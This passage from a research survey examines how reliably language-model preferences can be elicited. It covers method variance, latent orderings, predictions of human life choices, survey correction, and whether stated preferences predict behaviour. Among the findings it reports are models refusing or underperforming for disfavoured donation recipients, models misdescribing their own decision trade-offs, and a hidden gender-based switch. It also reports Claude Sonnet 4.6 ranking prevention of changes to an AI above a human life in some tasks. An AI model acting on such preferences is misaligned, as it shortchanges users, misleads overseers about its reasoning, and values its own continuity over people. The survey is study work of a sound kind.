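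The five methods produce scores in different units, so Hung put each model's scores from each method on a common scale. Hung then divided the variation in the scores among its possible sources. Two of these sources concern differences between models. If one model objects to shutdown more than the others do under every method, that adds to the variance $\sigma^2_{\text{stable}}$. If it does so in forced choices but not on the ramps, that adds to $\sigma^2_{\text{method}}$. The estimates were 0.0279 and 0.1963, which gives

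$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{method}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{stable}}+\sigma^2_{\text{method}}} = \frac{0.1963}{0.0279+0.1963} = 87.6\%$$

The method accounted for 87.6% of the differences between the models' preferences. Limited data would push this figure above zero even if the method had no effect. In 200 simulated datasets with no method effect, it averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. Removing any one method or model from the real data left the figure between 78% and 93%.

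The generalisability coefficient applies the same estimates to a practical question. It is the share of the variation in a study's results that would carry over to new methods and new repetitions. With $n$ methods and $r$ rounds, and with 0.3279 as the variance between repetitions, it is

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{n} + \dfrac{0.3279}{nr}}$$

One method and one round give $0.0279/0.5521$, or 0.051. Hung's full design of five methods and five rounds gives 0.348. Asking the same question more often helps very little, because the method's own effect never averages out. Even with unlimited repetitions, a single method could not get above 0.124. Hung calculates that reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 methods.

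The 87.6% is easy to misread, because it leaves out every preference that the models share. If all of them would rather do engaging work than repetitive work, that agreement doesn't distinguish one from another and does not count as signal. Hung also reports the variance that the models have in common, of which 0.1883 is stable across methods and 0.3124 is not. Adding these to the calculation gives the share for a single model's whole set of preferences:

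$$\frac{0.3124+0.1963}{0.1883+0.0279+0.3124+0.1963} \approx 70\%$$

The coefficient for the full design also rises, from 0.348 to about 0.65. The method still affects the answers more than any stable preferences do, but researchers can determine what current models generally prefer more reliably than how the models differ.

Hung's results for single outcomes need the same caution. The coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight but zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, memory between conversations and the option to leave a distressing conversation. Zero means that the study found no stable differences between the models on these outcomes, and Hung points out that the models may not have been indifferent to them.

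The estimates cover only five of the eight models. Hung dropped Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3 because they gave too few usable answers. Claude refused 18.4% of the scored questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. Those zeros may be a way of abstaining when a question requires a number. If so, Hung excluded Claude partly because of its response to the method, which is one of the effects under study.

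The figure of 38 methods is also uncertain, because it depends on new methods differing from each other about as much as these five do. Forced choice and self-prediction gave nearly identical rankings of the outcomes, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. Forced choice correlated with the ramps at only 0.01 and −0.29. The five methods therefore amount to about three, and adding more variants of forced choice would produce agreement but little new information.

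The negative correlation could be a mistake, because Hung had to write the favourable wording for the verbal ramp and can't fully rule out an error in its direction. The ramps also depend on which levels the researcher offers, and for four outcomes those levels varied something other than intensity, such as probability or delay. Removing those four outcomes lowered the estimate from 87.6% to 77.7%, so this problem explains only a small part of the result.

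All eight models ran with reasoning switched on. The disagreement between methods is therefore not just a product of answers given without any thought.

### Several stable orderings in one model

A model with several stable preference rankings instead of one could also give inconsistent answers. Suppose a model ranks three options as A, B, C in a third of its runs, as B, C, A in another third, and as C, A, B in the rest. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The overall preferences form a cycle even though every run follows a consistent ranking. Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in the eighteenth century.

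*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, people in danger from a runaway car, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and each model saw every pair in four wordings and both orders.

They first checked whether a single ranking plus noise could explain the answers. If each item has a fixed value and the noise is the same for all items, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time must choose A over C at least 70% of the time. Nearly every model broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order were held fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but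 the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. In ranking $k$, which applies with probability $\pi_k$, item $i$ has the score $\theta_{ik}$. The chance of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the share of choices made at random. They summarised each result as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 when a single ranking has all the weight and 2 when two rankings have equal weight.

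| Model | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |

The number was 2.57 for people's answers to the moral dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored protecting doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking, which resembled the largest human component.

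The mixtures usually predicted choices between pairs not used to fit them at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives. This is good evidence that the inconsistencies have some structure, but it doesn't show that the structure consists of values. It took almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, even though each city has only one population. Denver was third among the 50 cities in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it could also produce several rankings of people or jokes.

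The highest counts are the least reliable, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. The mixture model also has no term for wording or order, so some of the rankings could partly reflect how the questions were asked. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that no evidence besides the choices has yet confirmed the rankings.

If the rankings are real, they could explain some of the disagreement between methods. A model might have one ranking that favours safe bets and another that favours large payoffs. If choice questions bring out the first more often and price questions the second, the model's answers would reverse even though neither ranking had changed. Chawla and colleagues used only forced choices, so their data can't show whether the same rankings reappear when a model sets prices or gives ratings. If they do, one set of rankings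 should fit the answers from every method, and only the weights $\pi_k$ should differ.

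## Checks against human choices and the model's later behaviour

When two elicitation methods disagree, we can't tell from the answers alone which is more accurate. GPT-4 chose the later reward about twice as often when it explained itself first, but either rate could be closer to what people would choose, or to what GPT-4 would do in another task. Agreement between methods is not much more informative. Hung's forced choices and self-predictions ranked the outcomes almost identically, but both could have the same bias.

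Researchers need to check a model's stated preferences against something other than the answers themselves, and the right check depends on what they want to measure. If the model stands in for people, researchers can compare its answers with people's answers to the same questions. If its answers are meant to describe its own tendencies, they should predict what it does in a separate conversation. If the answers are advice, researchers can specify what the user wants and see whether the advice follows from it.

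### Choosing between two lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest case for direct elicitation. The researchers gave Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. In a published sample story that was not used in the experiment, Mia tours in a folk band with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

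The researchers started with 28 stories. They randomly varied the income, age at death and era of each life, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. This produced 21,270 different pairs. Their analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to match American adults in age, gender, race, education and income.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs, told it that it was an adult American, and instructed it to reply with only a letter. They also wrote the beginning of its reply, up to the word "Option", so it only had to add A or B. In a second run, GPT-5.4 chose after reasoning at a medium setting. Both runs took place before any of the human results were public, so the model could not have memorised them.

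| Used to predict a person's choice | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.217 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, letter only | 0.326 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 0.356 | 68% |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, by five to seven percentage points. But one other person is a weak benchmark. The correlation of 0.217 implies that the average answer of three or four people would predict a person's choice about as well as GPT-5.4's letter, and the average of five about as well as its choice after reasoning. The model is still useful because asking it is much cheaper than asking five people.

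People predict each other poorly because they are inconsistent and have different tastes. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-5.4 when it gave only a letter. Abdel Haq and colleagues separate the two causes by assuming that a person answers at random with probability $\nu$ and otherwise follows a fixed preference. Two answers by one person to the same question then have a correlation of $(1-\nu)^2$. The observed correlation was 0.489, which implies that about 30% of answers were random. The correlation between people was lower still because their tastes differ. On average, about 80% of people truly preferred one life and 20% the other.

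Suppose GPT-5.4 always knew which life the majority preferred and chose it, apart from its own random errors. Its letter-only choices would then correlate with a person's at

$$\sqrt{0.489}\times\sqrt{0.832}\times(1-2\times0.204)\approx 0.38$$

where 0.832 is the correlation between GPT-5.4's own repeated answers. The actual correlation of 0.326 is 86% of this ceiling, and the figure rises to 92% with reasoning. Abdel Haq and colleagues interpret these percentages as how often GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority's preference. The estimates are imprecise, with a margin of error of more than 20 points either way, but they suggest that the model had little room left to improve.

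The order of the stories still affected GPT-5.4. In the letter-only run, its position bias was about five times as strong as people's and in the opposite direction, but randomising the order kept this from distorting the comparison much. In an earlier test with GPT-4o, the labels "1" and "2", which Goli and Singh used, shifted choices towards the first option, while "A" and "B" produced almost no typical bias.

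The human answers are stated preferences too, so the experiment can't show whether people would give up income for a longer life at the rate their answers imply.

### Good predictions with the wrong exchange rates

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting people's choices but worse at reproducing the trade-offs behind them. Abdel Haq and colleagues calculated the value of longevity in terms of income by dividing longevity's weight in the choices by income's weight. When GPT-5.4 answered with only a letter, its weight was 1.84 times the human weight for longevity and 1.27 times for income, so it valued longevity at $1.84/1.27 \approx 1.45$ times the human rate. After reasoning, the weights were 2.02 and 0.89 times the human weights, or about 2.27 times the human rate.

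The other OpenAI models show how loosely the two kinds of accuracy are connected:

| Model | Correlation with a person's choice | Value of longevity, compared with people | Importance of hardship at work, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, letter only | 0.326 | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 0.356 | +126% | +75% |
| o3 | 0.356 | +42% | +76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.329 | −31% | −31% |
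| GPT-4o | 0.279 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.259 | −72% | +34% |

GPT-4o came closest to the human value of longevity, although it was one of the weaker predictors. The gaps between the models' values and the human value have wide margins of error. The data are consistent with GPT-5.4 valuing longevity exactly as people do when it answers with only a letter, but not when it reasons first.

A model can get most choices right with the wrong exchange rate because most choices aren't close. It can also get them right with the wrong discount rate. If a test of patience offered only 25% and 100% annual interest for waiting, an error-free model that discounts at 90% a year and error-free people who discount at 28% would both refuse 25% and accept 100%. The model would predict every choice correctly with a discount rate more than three times too high.

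The model that predicts individuals best can misrepresent how much people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it will be right about a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. A model that reproduces the split, picking that life in 80% of its runs, will be right only 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). But anyone who treated the first model's answers as a survey sample would conclude that everybody agrees. GPT-5.4 was closer to the first model because it rarely changed its answer.

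Telling GPT-5.4 more about each respondent changed its choices but did not consistently bring them closer to that person's. Abdel Haq and colleagues added the person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as money, risk and longevity. With all of this information, the correlation rose from 0.326 to 0.356 for letter-only answers but fell from 0.356 to 0.331 for answers with reasoning. GPT-5.4 seems to predict what a typical American prefers much better than how one American's preferences differ from another's.

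Shopping experiments also show that models' choices can indicate which way a cue shifts people's choices, but not by how much. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model was more likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practical use, as people are. Describing the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal purchase raised the premium share by 248%. Paying with a gift card rather than a checking account raised it by only 36%, although similar changes have substantial effects on people.

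### Correcting a model with a small human sample

If a model's errors follow a pattern, researchers can learn the pattern from a small human survey and correct for it. Market researchers have reason to try this because conjoint surveys are expensive. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe used GPT's answers to estimate consumers' willingness to pay. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) cites this work as evidence that a model's survey answers can resemble people's.

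Resemblance between model and human answers isn't enough to justify combining them. Wang and colleagues combined 50 human choices between COVID-19 vaccines with growing numbers of model answers. The estimated preferences remained far from the human ones, and with most models the error grew as the researchers added more model answers.

For example, suppose 66% of people would choose the later of two rewards, but a model chooses it only 20% of the time. Pooling 100 human answers with 900 model answers gives a share of about 25%. With 9,900 model answers, the share falls to about 20%, even further from the human figure of 66% that it is meant to estimate.

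Wang and colleagues propose a correction in two steps. First, people and the model answer the same questions, and the researchers estimate how human choices relate to the model's. In the example, they might find that people choose the later reward 90% of the time when the model does, and 60% of the time when the model chooses the sooner one. Then the model answers many new questions alone, and the researchers replace each of its choices with these probabilities. A "later" from the model counts as 0.9 of a vote for the later reward, and a "sooner" counts as 0.6 of a vote for it. The corrected share is

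$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.6=0.66$$

which is the human share.

For a full conjoint survey, let $g_j(x,z)$ be the estimated probability that a person chooses option $j$, given the attributes $x$ of the options and the model's choice $z$. Let $\sigma_j(x;\beta)$ be the probability that a logit model with attribute weights $\beta$ gives to the same option. With $n$ questions answered only by the language model, the corrected weights are those that maximise

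$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j g_j(x_i,z_i)\,\ln\sigma_j(x_i;\beta)$$

The correction uses the estimated human probabilities, whereas an ordinary fit would use 1 for the option the model chose and 0 for the others.

This approach depends on the gap between people and the model being easier to learn than people's preferences themselves. That is plausible if the model makes the same simple mistake everywhere. But GPT-4's impatience could differ from people's by one amount at short delays and another at long ones, and a correction learned only from short delays would then fail at long ones. Switching to a new model or prompt is less of a problem, because researchers can ask the new version the old questions and reuse the human answers.

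In the vaccine study, the correction reduced the amount of human data needed by between 24.9% and 79.8%, so a survey that would otherwise require 1,000 human answers would need roughly 200 to 750. The correction also worked in a second study, on choices between sports cars. *Large Language Models for Market Research* had funding from OpenAI but still concludes that model answers are not a direct substitute for human ones.

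The gains were largest when GPT-4o reasoned step by step before choosing. When the model's answers are corrected, the best elicitation method is the one whose answers help most in predicting human choices, even if those answers are further from the human average. GPT-5.4's choices between lives might therefore be more useful when it reasons first than when it answers with only a letter, even though its error in valuing longevity is larger when it reasons.

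### Preferences and donation advice

Human choices cannot confirm a claim about how a model tends to behave. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the preferences of five unnamed leading models with the models' behaviour in separate conversations.

Each model first stated its preferences among 72 possible donation recipients. It chose the recipient it preferred in all 2,556 pairs, and also ranked 36 of the recipients directly. The ranking from these choices correlated with the direct ranking at 0.91 to 0.92, depending on the model.

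The models then advised a user who was deciding between two recipients. The ranking implied by this advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the ranking from the preference questions. When the models divided 100,000 dollars among the 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. No prompt told the models to act on their preferences.

These are high correlations, but "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are very similar questions. A model that rates one charity as more effective would naturally give the same answer to both. The prompt for pairs also described the decision as subjective, which Slama and colleagues think may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The correlations show that the preferences carry over to a closely related task, but not that they guide the models' behaviour more generally.

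Slama and colleagues also measured refusals by running a version without a scripted opening to the reply and counting how many attempts it took to get a usable recommendation. All five models refused more often when the pair included recipients they preferred less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

Another experiment tested whether the models worked harder for recipients they preferred. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, one showed signs of the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. In one of the two models with a positive effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out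 of 9,427.

Refusals on this task were also inconsistent across models. Two models never refused. Of the other three, one refused more often when the donation would go to recipients it liked less, one did the reverse, and one showed no significant pattern. The model that refused more often for recipients it liked less was also more likely to say in those cases that answering would be cheating, so its preferences may also have affected the reasons it gave.

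On longer tasks, which involved web searches, programming and computer security, the models did about equally well for their five favourite and five least favourite recipients. But this test could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on the reading questions. On the easier set of 53 tasks, each model made 1,325 attempts for each group of recipients, which leaves a margin of error of up to nearly four percentage points.

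Even if the preferences truly had no effect on performance, they could still be meaningful. An accountant may prefer one charity to another and still keep the books of both equally well. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful similarly leads them to perform equally well regardless of their preferences. Effort may also be a more sensitive measure than accuracy. *Value Leakage* found that how long models persisted in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

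Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so their experiment doesn't show whether preferences stated after reasoning would predict behaviour better. Researchers could measure a model's preference ranking with reasoning off and on, then compare how well each ranking predicts the model's later refusals and effort. The comparison could show which ranking predicts better only if the two differed enough.

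### General principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* used a looser check, comparing a model's answer about a general principle with its choices in specific situations. In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable. It then chose to swerve a car away from five pedestrians when this would kill one other person, but not when it would kill two.

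For 23 general questions, the researchers compared how often a model favoured a principle in the abstract with how often it followed that principle in specific situations. The average difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, though it did take sides in specific situations.

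These differences are hard to interpret as broken principles. Agreeing to sacrifice one person for five doesn't commit anyone to sacrificing two. Another general question was whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. A model could answer yes, as a description of how people behave, and still choose the richer partner when told to play a particular character. Some of the difference may also be chance, because the general share came from only ten rewordings of each question. If a model answered at random, two sets of ten answers would differ by about 18 points on average.

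In the example about partners, GPT-4.1 chose a very attractive partner over one with a higher income when it answered as Peter, but chose the higher income when it answered as Kate, who had the same looks and salary as Peter. It cited compatibility as the reason for the second choice and did not mention gender, the only thing that had changed.

### Preferences inferred from medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues designed a more precise comparison in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They gave models medical cases and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, each model estimated the probability that the patient was ill.

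With both answers, researchers can infer how bad the model considers each kind of mistake. If the probability of illness is $p$, the expected costs are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_D$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness and $c_D$ the cost of deferring. If deferring is too costly to be worthwhile, the best rule is to diagnose illness whenever $p$ is above $c_{FP}/(c_{FP}+c_{FN})$. A model that starts to diagnose at 20% is therefore treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it says that a missed illness is ten times as bad, it should start at about 9%.

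Yamin and colleagues fitted these costs to the decisions and also asked each model to state them. The table shows how often the model's decision was the best one under each set of costs. For the last column, the researchers included the true probability of illness in the prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
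| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The models were poor at describing their own trade-offs, and usually exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions they were used to explain. Matching most decisions is also easy when a model nearly always defers, as some did, because a very low cost of deferring explains almost all of them. Even allowing for both points, a stated cost that matches only 24% of decisions describes them poorly.

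When GPT-5 reasoned more, its stated costs matched its decisions much more often, although its fitted costs matched them slightly less often. This is some evidence that reasoning helps a model describe how it decides, but it comes from one model, and even with more reasoning the stated costs did not match the decisions in about two-fifths of cases.

Putting the probability of illness in the prompt made models more likely to commit to a diagnosis. It also changed the fitted costs, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. Costs inferred from decisions therefore also depend on how the model is asked, and may not apply when the prompt presents the same case differently.

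Yamin and colleagues also ran a check suited to advice, in which they told the models which costs to use. The models' decisions usually moved towards the requested trade-off, but some moved too little or too far. For GPT-5, the fitted costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. A doctor who told the model how cautious to be could therefore not assume that it would follow the instruction.

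### The same choice in a different task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) changed only the task in which the choice appeared, whereas the medical study changed what the model knew. Five models chose between the same two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. They could reason briefly before choosing A or B.

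In one experiment, models judged which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task had a statistically significant effect in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the prompt had a significant effect in 10%, and changing the temperature did in 5%, which is about the rate expected by chance. Researchers who test only new wordings could therefore conclude that a preference is stable when a new task would change it.

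A second experiment used 50 outcomes similar to those in *Utility Engineering*, including sums of money, lives saved and limits on AI. The overall rankings were very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the outcomes again ranged from trivial to catastrophic. Closer comparisons were less stable. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings.

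The exchange rates changed even more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure probably overstates the instability, because random error alone would make the highest of five estimates differ from the lowest, and the ratio can become huge when an outcome's value is near zero. Comparisons with one million or 100 million dollars mostly avoid the problem of values near zero, but the amount of money equivalent to a human life still nearly doubled between settings.

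A discount rate is also an exchange rate, between money now and money later, so it may be just as sensitive to the task. The bare question used in most preference studies isn't a neutral starting point either. Of the five settings, only the Reddit post produced rankings that differed more from the others. Trhlik and colleagues found the same broad patterns when the models answered with a single letter, so the written reasoning was not the main cause.

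These results don't show whether the task changes what a model prefers or only what it thinks the user wants to publish. A model asked to write a Reddit post could give an opinion that suits Reddit without acting on it anywhere else. To test this, researchers could have a model write the post and then, in the same conversation, make a related decision that won't appear in the post. If the decision matches the opinion in the post, the task has affected more than what the model wrote.
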